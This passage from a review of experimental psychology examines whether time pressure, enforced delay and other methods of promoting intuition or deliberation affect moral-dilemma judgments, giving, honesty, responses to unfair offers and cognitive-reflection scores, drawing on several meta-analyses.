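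They also ran an experiment on cognitive load with 311 Swedish students. Those under load accepted the harm in 46.0% of cases and the others in 50.7%. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = 0.11).

Gürçay and Baron (2017) propose a model that would explain why such results conflict. In their model, both answers come to mind from the start and compete, so a deadline should not generally favour either. Which one people choose depends on the person, since some lean towards saving the greater number across dilemmas, and on the dilemma, since some dilemmas lead nearly everyone to refuse. They tested this in three small experiments by telling participants to answer intuitively or reflectively, and in the third they added time pressure and enforced delay. Neither these conditions nor the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas reliably predicted people's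 answers. Mouse tracking showed that participants sometimes changed their minds before answering, in both directions.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) imposed what they call extreme time pressure in four online experiments with 2,264 participants, using only personal dilemmas. They told hurried participants to think fast and the others to wait and consider the scenario carefully. They found consequentialist answers even under this pressure and concluded that people have consequentialist intuitions. Because they combined time rules with instructions about how to think, and didn't check how well either worked, it is hard to say what the time limit contributed. But participants who can barely finish reading before they answer have little chance to override a first intuition, so Greene's model does not easily explain their consequentialist answers.

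A smaller experiment in Japan also goes against the prediction. Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) had 119 students judge the switch case under time pressure and again after time to deliberate. Acceptance fell from 52.9% to 43.7%. Random answers under time pressure would pull acceptance toward 50%, so they can't explain a result above 50%. However, the students answered the same question twice and may have changed their minds for other reasons.

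### What people answer first

According to Greene's model, people who end up accepting the harm should usually have been inclined to refuse it a moment earlier.

Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this with the two-response method, which asks people for a hasty answer and then a considered one. In more than 70% of cases where the final answer was consequentialist (accepting the sacrifice), the first answer was too. Most people who accepted the sacrifice after deliberating had therefore not needed to deliberate to reach that answer.

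Still, up to 30% of final consequentialist answers began as refusals, as in the model. Whether thinking makes the group more consequentialist then depends on how many other people switched from a consequentialist answer to a refusal.

Participants who gave a consequentialist first answer may also have deliberated while reading, before the deadline began. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, used a method that depends less on how quickly people decide. They tested whether people who refuse to do the harm are at all sensitive to the lives at stake, using ordinary dilemmas and reversed versions of them. In the reversed trolley case, the trolley is heading for one man, and pulling the lever would send it into five. Nobody has a moral reason to pull that lever, so someone who refuses in the ordinary case purely from an aversion to harm should be equally sure of both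 refusals.

People who refused to sacrifice one person to save five were less confident in the ordinary cases than in the reversed ones, so the five lives must have mattered to them. They were just as torn when they also had to memorise a complex pattern of dots, which should have hampered deliberation. Białek and De Neys conclude that Type 1 processing produces both a deontological and a consequentialist intuition.

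### Separating two inclinations

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma allows only a yes or a no, so the acceptance rates compared so far don't show why people refuse. Someone may refuse to push because the thought of harming a person horrifies her, or because she gives little weight to the number of lives saved. If refusals rise under time pressure, either people's aversion to harm has grown or their concern for the number saved has shrunk. Greene's model predicts the second, because it attributes that concern to deliberation.

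In 2013 Conway and Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to tell these apart. It uses the same trick as Białek and De Neys's reversed cases. In an incongruent dilemma, the harm saves more people than it hurts, so the two inclinations conflict. In a congruent dilemma, the harm does more damage than it prevents, so both inclinations favour refusing. The method assumes that consequences decide a person's answer with probability U. When they don't, an aversion to harm decides it with probability D, and when neither does, the person accepts the harm. Refusals therefore occur at these rates:

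congruent dilemmas: U + (1 − U) × D

incongruent dilemmas: (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U. Dividing the incongruent rate by (1 − U) then gives D.

Suppose people answering at their own pace refuse the harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and D = 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The table adds three invented groups who answer in a hurry.

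| Group | Refuse, congruent | Refuse, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced | 85% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Hurried, less concern for consequences | 82.5% | 70% | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Hurried, stronger aversion to harm | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Hurried, a fifth of answers random | 78% | 58% | 0.20 | 0.725 |

Only the second row supports Greene, but an experimenter who used just the ordinary, incongruent dilemmas would count the third row as support too, because refusals on those dilemmas rise from 60% to 70% in both.

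The last row shows a weakness of the method. Random answers pull both refusal rates towards 50%, which shrinks the difference between them, so U falls by a fifth although nobody cares less about consequences. Quinlan and Cohen make the general point that process dissociation assumes anyone who considers the consequences will give the matching answer every time, so any slip counts as a lack of concern. This matters especially for deadlines, which are likely to cause slips. A fall in U under time pressure would fit either Greene's model or carelessness, and carelessness would be the better guess if D fell as well.

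Refusing to sacrifice someone usually means doing nothing, so a person who freezes when hurried will refuse to push. Under process dissociation, that refusal counts as an aversion to harm. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) therefore developed the CNI model, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). To do this, they needed dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act.

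Imagine that another bystander is about to push the man off the footbridge and you could stop him. The norm against killing now favours acting, while the number of lives favours standing still. Someone who cares about the norm will refuse to push in the original case and will step in here. Someone who freezes will do nothing in either. In the model, the probabilities of doing nothing are

original footbridge: (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

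stopping the pusher: C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

A stronger preference for inaction makes people less likely to act in two kinds of dilemma: when a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, and when a norm requires an action that would do more harm than good. A stronger sensitivity to norms makes people less likely to act in the first kind and more likely to act in the second. Less concern for consequences has the same effects, so researchers need two more kinds of dilemma, in which norms and consequences agree, to distinguish it from sensitivity to norms.

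The third parameter, a general preference for inaction, can change the conclusion. Conway and Gawronski found that memorising a string of characters lowered U, a result that *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) counts among the evidence for Greene's model. When Gawronski and colleagues applied the CNI model to a similar task, the load raised people's preference for inaction and left their sensitivity to consequences unchanged. In an ordinary dilemma, being more reluctant to act looks the same as being more deontological.

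Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021) used the CNI model to study decision time. In their first experiment, they assigned 199 people to time pressure or enforced delay. In the second, they told 168 people either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take their time and deliberate. These instructions did not change response times as intended, so the second experiment is a weaker test of the effect of time.

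Research on reflection more generally doesn't consistently find that it makes people attend to consequences. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made participants more sensitive to moral norms but did not affect their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. Under Greene's model, the extra thought should have made them more sensitive to consequences.

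Quinlan and Cohen would not accept any of these estimates as a test of Greene's model, because both methods assume that answers come from the few inclinations they measure. Neither method accounts for someone who asks what a decent person would do, or who guesses. This is a fair objection to how U and C are interpreted. It matters less for a comparison between randomly assigned groups, where a difference would still show that the time rule had changed something.

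### The pooled evidence

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used the same four methods as the cooperation studies pooled by Rand and by Kvarven and colleagues. One method, induction, covers both instructions and prompts, such as the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that Paxton and colleagues (2012) gave people before the dilemmas.

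Rehren expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and counted it as positive when more deliberation went with more consequentialist answers. The average was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If half of people accept the harm to begin with, 0.06 corresponds to an increase of about 3 percentage points and the top of the interval to about 5, compared with a difference of 21 points in Suter and Hertwig's main result.

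The average study had about 195 participants. By the formula used above for cooperation, an experiment of that size with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations, nearly seven times the pooled average. Detecting a true effect of 0.06 with the same probability would take about 8,700 participants.

Even 0.06 is probably too high. Chance pushes the results of small studies in both directions, so if they were published regardless of outcome, about as many should show deliberation making people less consequentialist as more. Rehren found almost no small published studies showing less, and a standard test for this imbalance was significant (p = 0.001). Peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.08, while the 12 results from theses and other work without peer review averaged −0.05. That work included a 2010 Harvard master's thesis that found no interference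 with consequentialist judgment in four experiments, one of which used time pressure.

Two methods are meant to correct for the missing studies. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are needed to make the results symmetrical, adds them, and averages again. It added 17 and gave g = −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. PET-PEESE, a newer method, gave −0.11, which is significantly below zero and would mean that deliberation makes people less consequentialist. But PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, and Rehren reads its result as a sign of no effect. Neither method can recover what the missing studies found, but both move the estimate away from Greene's prediction.

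Of the 109 results, 33 came from time limits, more than from any other method. On their own, time limits had no significant average effect. Only combinations of methods, such as a deadline with an instruction to think fast, had a significant average effect, and it was the opposite of the one predicted (g = −0.09, p = 0.043). This group includes the experiments by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo and one by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) with 2,686 people.

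Rehren also pooled the 12 studies that allow process dissociation, including those by Kroneisen and Steghaus, with 2,577 participants in total. More deliberation went with a higher U (g = 0.11), but the interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.23, p = 0.079). Of the main estimates, this is the most favourable to Greene, and it comes from the measure that best fits the model. However, random answers lower U, so a small positive effect would also be expected if people who are hurried or distracted make more mistakes.

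An average near zero could hide real effects in both directions, and the results vary much more than chance would produce. Rehren attributes 80.9% of the variation to differences among results from the same study and only 2.2% to differences between studies. These shares are rough because the studies averaged fewer than two results each. Still, Tinghög and colleagues found a large difference of this kind within a study, when the same people, under the same time rule, shifted one way on the footbridge dilemma and the other way on the lifeboat dilemma.

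### Defences of Greene's model

One defence is that the experiments did too little to change how people thought. As in the cooperation experiments, a deadline may come too late to prevent deliberation, or may just confuse people. Just over half of the results in the meta-analysis came from studies that checked in some way whether the method had worked, and nearly all of those checks succeeded. Results with successful checks averaged g = 0.11, significantly above zero (p = 0.039).

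That gives the defence some support, but not much. The average was not significantly higher than in studies with failed checks or none, and it is one of many subgroup estimates, none corrected for missing studies. Most of the checks also only compared response times, which can't show that the faster group deliberated less. Combining methods should strengthen the effect on thinking, yet the studies that combined them are the ones that came out negative. Rehren also points out that if the methods don't work, the studies provide no evidence for Greene's model either, including those its supporters have cited.

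Another defence is that including impersonal dilemmas, where the model predicts little or no effect, would dilute the average. Greene and colleagues argued in 2008 that only personal dilemmas on which people disagree substantially are suitable for testing the model. Other researchers defended the underlying distinction in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (2011), with a new analysis of a large data set and a cross-cultural study.

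Rehren's results don't support this. Studies that used only personal dilemmas averaged g = 0.03 (p = 0.51), slightly less than studies that used only impersonal ones. Those that used only personal dilemmas on which people disagree averaged 0.05 (p = 0.24). The distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas is not quite the one that mattered in Suter and Hertwig's experiments, which was between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. But pushing someone off the footbridge is the clearest case of harm as a means, and Tinghög and colleagues found that hurried people accepted it more often.

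The predicted effect did appear in student samples and in European samples, averaging 0.15 in each. Suter and Hertwig's participants were European students, so their finding may hold for people like them. But Greene's model doesn't explain why the effect should hold only for students or Europeans, and Rehren found no version of the model that had predicted this.

Some critics go further and argue that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of consequentialism, since someone indifferent to the victim would give the same answer as a consequentialist. Rehren finds this persuasive but notes that it would also undermine most of the evidence for Greene's model, which comes from sacrificial dilemmas in brain-scan studies as well as time-limit studies. Complaints about the quality of the experiments also apply to the evidence for the model. Many of the 68 studies had small samples and very few had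 registered their plans in advance, but the early studies that supported the model had the same faults.

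## Does time change giving, honesty and reactions to unfair offers?

People seem to accept unfair offers more often when they have to wait ten minutes or more before answering. Time limits and delays of a few seconds have no reliable average effect on how much people give, how often they lie or whether they reject a very unfair offer. The longer waits may work mainly by letting anger fade, so they are weak evidence about what people choose after more thought.

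### Giving money

The social heuristics hypothesis makes no firm prediction about the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. People who regularly cooperate all get richer because cooperation creates money, whereas two people who exchange equal gifts gain nothing. Giving is therefore a profitable habit only if people who look selfish lose out elsewhere, for instance because colleagues stop cooperating with them.

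In *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) argued that the penalty for seeming uncaring falls mostly on women. They cite research in which people liked such women less and were less willing to help, hire or promote them. Women, but not men, would therefore learn to give by habit, so pushing people towards intuition should raise giving only among women.

To test this, Rand and colleagues pooled 22 dictator-game experiments with 4,366 participants. Thirteen were their own unpublished work, including failed pilots, and nine came from other teams. Some used time limits, and some gave participants numbers to remember. In others, participants first wrote about a time when following their intuition, or reasoning carefully, had turned out well or badly. The analysis included participants who had broken the time rules.

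Women gave 3.8 percentage points more of their money when pushed towards intuition (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.7). Men gave 2.0 points less, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The estimated difference between the two effects was 5.5 points. If this difference is real, it is a case of divergence, because the two effects nearly cancel. With slightly more women than men in the sample, average giving rises by only about one point.

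The evidence is weaker for time limits than for the other methods. The sex difference was 6.4 points in the memory experiments, 6.1 in the writing experiments and 2.7 in the time-limit experiments, although these three figures do not differ significantly. Testing whether a time rule affects women and men differently also takes many people, since researchers have to compare two differences. The total sample needed for an 80% chance of success is about

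16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

which is four times the number given by the formula used above for cooperation. With a standard deviation of about 25 points, as in Rand and colleagues' data, a sex difference of 5.5 points requires about 2,600 people and one of 2.7 points about 10,800. The 22 experiments averaged about 200 people each.

Rand and colleagues also examined whether social roles explained the sex difference. In three of the experiments, 1,831 people had rated how well words such as "dominant" and "tender" described them. Deliberation reduced giving most among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms. Rand and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that these women face the usual expectations of women and so form the usual habits, but drop those habits when they reflect. However, the three experiments were already among the 22, so the result does not independently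 confirm the sex difference. All three also used the writing exercise, not a time limit.

A year earlier, in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, Espinosa and Kovářík (2015) reanalysed several published experiments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that encouraging reflection makes men less prosocial but has no effect on women. One of their data sets came from students who played the dictator game in October 2010 and again in May 2011. Both sexes gave less the second time, and men's giving fell more. Playing a game twice is a poor substitute for deliberating about it, since people also learn from experience. Still, the two analyses have conflicting results about which sex responds to reflection, which suggests that at least one of the results is due to chance.

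Sex differences in giving are small to begin with. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson pooled dictator games and found that women gave an anonymous recipient 2.3 points more than men. The median study had a 9% chance of detecting a difference that small.

*Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with more than 12,000 participants, found that pushing people towards intuition had an average effect on giving very close to zero. Intuition went with more selfish behaviour in 57% of the experiments and more generous behaviour in 43%, and most of the individual effects were not significant. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time if intuition had no effect. Fromell and colleagues considered whether opposite effects in different groups might be cancelling out, but concluded that their results offer little support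 for dual-process theories of giving.

### Helping someone in trouble

Two recent studies of helping found large effects of time pressure, in opposite directions.

In *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping*, Zha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 153 children aged 4 to 6. Half heard a fast alarm and a countdown telling them that their ride was leaving in 10 seconds. The others heard a calm alarm and a voice telling them that their ride would not come for a long time. The experimenter then knocked over a box of crayons, apparently by accident. Children scored 1 if they helped without prompting, 0.5 if they helped only after the experimenter had started picking up the crayons, and 0 if they didn't help. The hurried children averaged about 0.45 and the others 0.70.

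Zha and colleagues conclude that young children need deliberation in order to help. But the hurried children had also been told that their ride was about to leave, which gave any child who believed it a good reason not to stop for crayons, however well she was thinking. Zha and colleagues also describe six-year-olds as better able to resist the pressure, but the gap between the two groups was practically the same at each age (0.26 points at ages four and five, and 0.23 at age six).

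In Zhang and Huang (2026), *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, time pressure made students choose to help more often. The study had 150 students in China read 30 short stories at their own pace. In each story, someone is in danger while the reader is busy with an important task, and the students chose whether to help. They chose to help in 34% of the stories when they had no time limit, 62% when they had 3 seconds to choose, and 69% when they had 1.9 seconds.

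These effects are very large for this field, and there are reasons to doubt their size. The stories were imaginary, so the students gave up nothing by choosing to help. The experiment's published statistics are also inconsistent. The reported test result implies that time pressure accounted for about 70% of the variation between students, but Zhang and Huang report 34%.

In a second experiment, students read the same stories with the names of friends, acquaintances and strangers added. They said they would help strangers 19% of the time with no time limit and 35% of the time when they had 1.9 seconds to answer. Both the level of helping and the effect of haste were about half those in the first experiment, which had also been mostly about strangers. For friends, helping rose from 91% to 98%. Random key presses can't explain that rise, since they would have pulled the figure down towards 50%,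 so haste may have made these students more willing to say they would help. The time limit may also have made the emergency more vivid, which would make helping more attractive without changing how much the students deliberated.

### Lying for money

Most research on time and honesty uses tasks in which nobody can catch an individual liar. In the best known, a participant rolls a die under a paper cup, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. If 30% of people claim a six whatever they rolled, the average rises to

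0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.25,

so researchers can estimate how much lying there was without knowing who lied.

In 2012, Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer used this task in two experiments. In both, people under time pressure reported higher numbers than people without it (Shalvi et al., 2013, *Honesty requires time*). The researchers concluded that cheating is the automatic response to temptation and that people look for a justification only when they have time. In the first experiment, participants rolled three times and had to report the first roll, so someone who rolled a two and then a six had a ready excuse for reporting the six. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) challenged this account in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, and Shalvi and colleagues replied that the new findings supported it.

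Each of the 2012 experiments had only 72 participants. With 36 honest people in each group, the two groups' average reported rolls would typically differ by about 0.4 by chance, and a difference would need to be about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Time pressure would produce a difference that large only if about a third of the hurried group claimed sixes instead of reporting honestly. In 2020, Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues published two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 428 and 297 participants. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either. In the larger one, a difference of about 0.3 would have been significant.

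Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist, found the reverse in a 2017 experiment. People under time pressure were less likely to send another participant a deceptive message, as Köbis and colleagues (2019) report. In 2019, Capraro, Jonathan Schulz and Rand again found more honesty under time pressure in a larger follow-up.

The two tasks differ in who loses money when someone lies. Someone who misreports a die takes money from a research budget, while someone who sends a false message cheats another player. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, whose authors include Nils Köbis, Shalvi, Bereby-Meyer and Rand, is a meta-analysis built around this difference. It combined 73 studies with 12,711 participants to measure how many people lied, and 50 studies with 6,473 participants to measure how large the lies were. It included experiments that used methods other than time pressure to push people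 towards intuition.

When the victim was abstract, intuition made more people lie, with a log odds ratio of 0.38. If 40% of people lie after deliberating, about 49% would lie on intuition. When the victim was a specific person, intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are intuitively tempted to take the money, but that an intuitive reluctance to hurt someone can cancel out this temptation. This would explain why lying does not rise when there is a specific victim, but it would explain why lying fell in Capraro's experiments only if the reluctance is sometimes stronger than the temptation.

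Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that many fewer studies involved a specific victim and that results varied widely. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. *The truth about lies* (2019), a broader meta-analysis, found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour, and most time-pressure experiments with dice measure lying in the same way as studies it covered.

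Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the victim explanation directly in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. They randomly assigned 764 people to decide under time pressure or at their own pace, and varied whether cheating would harm a specific person or an abstract one. They had preregistered a prediction that time pressure would increase cheating, but found no significant effect. Since people often decide quickly without a deadline, a comparison with an enforced delay might have shown more, but the experiment was still a fair test of the victim explanation. *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a study of adolescents, offers another explanation for the mixed results: people who value honesty might be more honest when rushed, while people who don't might be more honest after thinking.

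### Unfair offers and long waits

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had proposers in Maastricht divide €10 in an ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Some responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. Others filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes between seeing the offer and deciding. Everyone knew the order of events from the start.

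Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tested a much longer wait in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (2008; a version appeared in a journal in 2015), an online experiment with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer either an equal split or eight units for themselves and two for the responder. Responders gave an answer, and only then learned that they could change it after 24 hours. Each unit was worth a euro in one version of the experiment. In the other, it was a lottery ticket worth a euro on average, with six prizes of €500, to imitate high stakes cheaply.

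| Experiment | Offer to responder | Wait | Accepted at once | Accepted after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | €1 of €10 | About 10 minutes | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel | €2 of €10 | About 10 minutes | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery | 2 of 10 tickets | 24 hours | 72.3% | 79.5% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | €2 of €10 | 24 hours | 57.4% | 60.6% |

The Maastricht effect is large, but it comes from very few people. Each group had 84 students, half of them responders. Espinosa and Kovářík put acceptance of all offers at 73.8% without the wait and 89.4% with it. Among 42 responders, the first figure means 11 rejections, so only about a dozen of those who decided at once can have been offered €2 or less. They were also unusually likely to reject low offers. Only 16% of them accepted €2, compared with 57% of people offered the same amount in the German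 cash version. In the journal version of their paper, Grimm and Mengel report that 60% to 80% of low offers were accepted after the wait.

Espinosa and Kovářík also ran a version in which responders answered at once and could change their answer after the questionnaire. They report that these responders rejected significantly less the second time. In both versions, they found a clear effect of waiting among men but not among women. Each group had only 19 to 26 women, which is too few to rule out an effect among women.

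The experiment by Oechssler and colleagues gives some evidence that people become more willing to accept unfair offers overnight, but hardly any that this depends on the stakes. They conclude that cooling off works when the stakes are high. In the high-stakes lottery version, 11 people switched from rejecting to accepting and 3 switched the other way, which is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.029) but would not be in a two-sided one. In the cash version, 9 switched to accepting and 6 to rejecting. Acceptance rose by 7 percentage points with lottery tickets and by 3 with cash, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment may also understate the overnight change if some people kept their first answer to be consistent.

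*The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) also found fewer rejections after a delay. But a delay made no difference in the investment game, in which one player sends money to another, who can choose to return some. Waiting seems to have weakened people's urge to punish unfairness without weakening their willingness to repay trust. A general shift towards self-interest would have reduced both, since keeping the money is the profitable choice in the investment game.

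### Does anger cool, or do people think again?

A responder who accepts €2 after ten minutes may have calmed down, or may have worked out that €2 is better than nothing. Grimm and Mengel gave responders one of three questionnaires during the delay. One asked trivial questions, such as their favourite colour, another contained puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and the third asked for opinions about social justice. The type of questionnaire made no significant difference. This is a first clue that responders calmed down, because solving puzzles leaves little attention for reconsidering an offer and should have reduced the effect of the delay if reasoning were responsible. However, there were so few low offers in each group that only a large reduction would have shown up.

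Other researchers have changed people's emotions directly. Fabiansson and Denson (2012), in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, made some participants angry, which led them to reject more offers from the person who had angered them. Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution and emotional regulation*, showed in five experiments that delays reduced costly punishment by reducing negative emotions, but that the effect depended on how people spent the delay. People punished less if they did a distracting task and more if they dwelt on their feelings. Those who reappraised the situation (thought about it in a different light) punished about as much as they would have without a delay.

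This is good evidence for cooling, because the distracted participants thought least about the offence and became more lenient, while those who thought it over more calmly did not change. In Suter and Hertwig's dilemma experiment, distraction during the wait also led to the same answers as deliberation.

Two findings fit the cooling account less well. Neo and colleagues found that people felt more satisfied and less disappointed after a delay, as the account predicts, but more satisfied people were more likely to reject the offer, the opposite of what it predicts. And in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment, people who had received the unfair offer still reported more anger and envy a day later than people who had received an equal split. Their anger and envy were about the same in the lottery version as in the cash version. Of the 11 people who switched to accepting in the lottery version,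 9 said, roughly, that two tickets were better than none. One wrote that they had first rejected the offer out of a desire for revenge on the other player, but reason had then prevailed.

People's explanations of their own choices are not very reliable. Oechssler and colleagues asked about emotions only once, after the final decision, so they couldn't tell whether anger had fallen overnight. The two accounts are also compatible. Nearly everyone can see at once that €2 is more than nothing, and as anger fades, that thought may begin to outweigh the wish for revenge without any new reasoning.

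### Ten seconds and ten minutes

If fading anger explains the effect of long waits, a wait of a few seconds should have little effect, because people don't calm down that fast. *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) tested delays of 1, 2, 8 and 15 seconds on 204 students. Each student responded to 64 offers, supposedly from 64 different people dividing £10, and was paid the outcome of one offer chosen at random.

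The delay did not significantly change how often students accepted offers of £1, £2 or £3. After a longer delay, they accepted offers of £4 slightly less often (p = 0.033) and equal splits slightly more often (p = 0.002). Ferguson and colleagues think people forgive mild unfairness by instinct and resent it only on reflection. They had predicted this pattern, but not the result for equal splits. The test of whether the effect of delay depended on the offer was significant only because it was one-sided (p = 0.0285).

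The experiment is hard to compare directly with those that used longer waits. A student on his fortieth offer has probably settled on a rule, such as refusing anything under £3, and is unlikely to be furious about the next offer. Students could also take as long as they liked after the one-second delay, so it wasn't a deadline.

Response times are another reason to keep the two kinds of delay apart. In Oechssler and colleagues' cash version, people who scored low on a short test of reflective thinking took a median of 56 seconds to reject the unfair offer when they first saw it. In the lottery-ticket version, similar people took 114 seconds. These decisions were supposed to be immediate and emotional, but they took several times as long as the 10 seconds that count as enforced delay in the cooperation experiments. A rule that makes people wait 10 seconds would not have affected most of them,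 whereas a day's wait gives people time to calm down, sleep and do something else. An effect of one kind of delay is therefore no reason to expect the same effect from the other.

### One theory for all of these decisions

In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) tried to explain these decisions with one theory. The meta-analysis covers cooperation, altruism, truth-telling, deontological responses to dilemmas, and positive and negative reciprocity (repaying kindness and punishing unkindness). It pools experiments on intuition and deliberation in general, so it does not isolate the effect of time.

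Capraro concludes that intuition favours heuristics tied to self-preservation. People avoid being harmed, dislike ending up with less than someone else, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so might bring harm on themselves. On this view, people have no general intuition to be good or selfish, so explaining an intuitive decision requires knowing what each choice threatens.

The theory can accommodate the near-zero average effects on cooperation and giving, because none of the three heuristics clearly favors generosity to strangers. A player in a public goods game might keep her money for fear of being exploited, or give it away for fear of getting a reputation for meanness. But if self-preservation can explain both choices, results near zero don't support the theory, and only predictions made in advance could test it.

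The dilemma results are harder to reconcile with this theory. If people intuitively avoid harming others, time pressure should make them refuse more sacrifices, as Greene's model also predicts. But Rehren's meta-analysis found an average effect close to zero, and Tinghög and colleagues found no significant effect of time pressure across their four dilemmas combined. Capraro might reply that people avoid harming others because of the risk to themselves, and that participants risk no retaliation for answering a hypothetical dilemma. In that case, most sacrificial dilemmas are poor tests of the theory, and their results can't support it either.

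The lying experiments give mixed support to the idea that people are averse to harming a specific person. It fits Capraro's own finding that people deceive each other less when rushed, and the absence of extra lying in Köbis and colleagues' studies with specific victims. It doesn't fit the results of Cheng and colleagues, who did not find more cheating when the victim was abstract.

Rejected offers are the best case for the third heuristic. Responders who turn down €2 refuse to end up with less than the proposer, and they do so less often after a long wait. But Ferguson and colleagues found no such change over 15 seconds for the most unequal offers, where the dislike of getting less should be strongest. The heuristic may describe what angry people do, however long they have had to think. If so, a deadline would matter much less than whether the person has calmed down.

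## Does making people wait make them reflect?

A wait of 10 or 20 seconds does not reliably make people reflect more. In two large online experiments, participants who had to wait solved trick questions no better than those who answered at their own pace, but those who had to explain their answers did better. A wait of a minute may help slightly.

Enforced delay works as intended only if people take longer to answer and spend the extra time thinking about the question. The usual check in the dilemma studies is response time, which doesn't show how people spent the delay. Someone who decides in 4 seconds and then watches the counter for another 16 has the same response time as someone who thinks for all 20.

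Researchers can also ask people how much they reflected, but the answers are only roughly accurate. In an experiment by Ozan Isler and Onurcan Yilmaz (2023), people's reports of their own reflection correlated only moderately with their performance (r = 0.40). Participants told to rely on reason reported more reflection than the control group but got no more questions right.

### Measuring reflection

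Most researchers who want a better check use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents first. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

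x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. Someone who answers 10 cents has probably accepted the first idea that came to mind, and someone who answers 5 has probably checked it. Someone who answers 1 cent may have misread the question or clicked at random. Researchers usually measure reflection by the number of correct answers and count the two kinds of mistake separately.

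A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so an experimenter can't sort responses to it in this way. If a deadline makes people rely on intuition, their answers to the bat-and-ball question will show a different pattern than if it makes them careless, but either effect could produce the same change in the share of people who choose to push in the footbridge dilemma.

The test has weaknesses. Scores depend partly on skill with numbers, and many participants in online studies have seen the test before. The wrong answers may also be a poor measure of how much people rely on intuition. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, cite evidence that people who enjoy complex thinking get more answers right, but people who say they trust their intuition don't give more of the tempting wrong answers.

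### Waits of 10 and 20 seconds

Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol (2020) compared several ways of encouraging reflection among 1,748 British residents. They used four less familiar questions that need little arithmetic. In one, you are running a race and pass the person in second place, and you have to say what place you are in now. Many people say first, but the correct answer is second.

One group was told to think for at least 20 seconds before answering each question, with a clock counting up and a reminder to consider the answer carefully. They got about 2.4 of the 4 questions right. Their score was within 0.05 standard deviations of the scores of two control groups, one that only took the test and one that first described an object in writing. With about 250 people in each group, the study can't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

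Another group had to write at least one sentence explaining each answer. A third group was trained before the test with three trick questions, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark (it was Noah), followed by the right answers and an explanation of each mistake. Compared with only taking the test, justification raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations and training by 0.52, each roughly half a question out of four. Doing both raised them by 0.54, hardly more than either alone.

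The delay might have failed because people ignored it, since 45% of the delay group answered at least one question too early. Those who always waited averaged 2.70 correct answers, and the rest averaged 2.02. An analysis of only the people who always waited would therefore have made the delay look effective. But Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol point out that reflective people probably read instructions more carefully, so they would have scored higher anyway.

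In a 2023 experiment, Isler and Yilmaz assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions and gave them five questions, three of them from Frederick's test. The control groups averaged 2.24 correct answers. Participants who could not answer until 10 or 20 seconds had passed did not score significantly higher, although all of them saw a reminder to think carefully.

| What participants did | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate gain in correct answers, out of 5 |
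|---|---|---|
| Long training, with explanations and a written summary | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Short training, with the right answers only | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Justified each answer in writing | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Earned £0.20 for each correct answer | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Waited 10 or 20 seconds | Not significant | |

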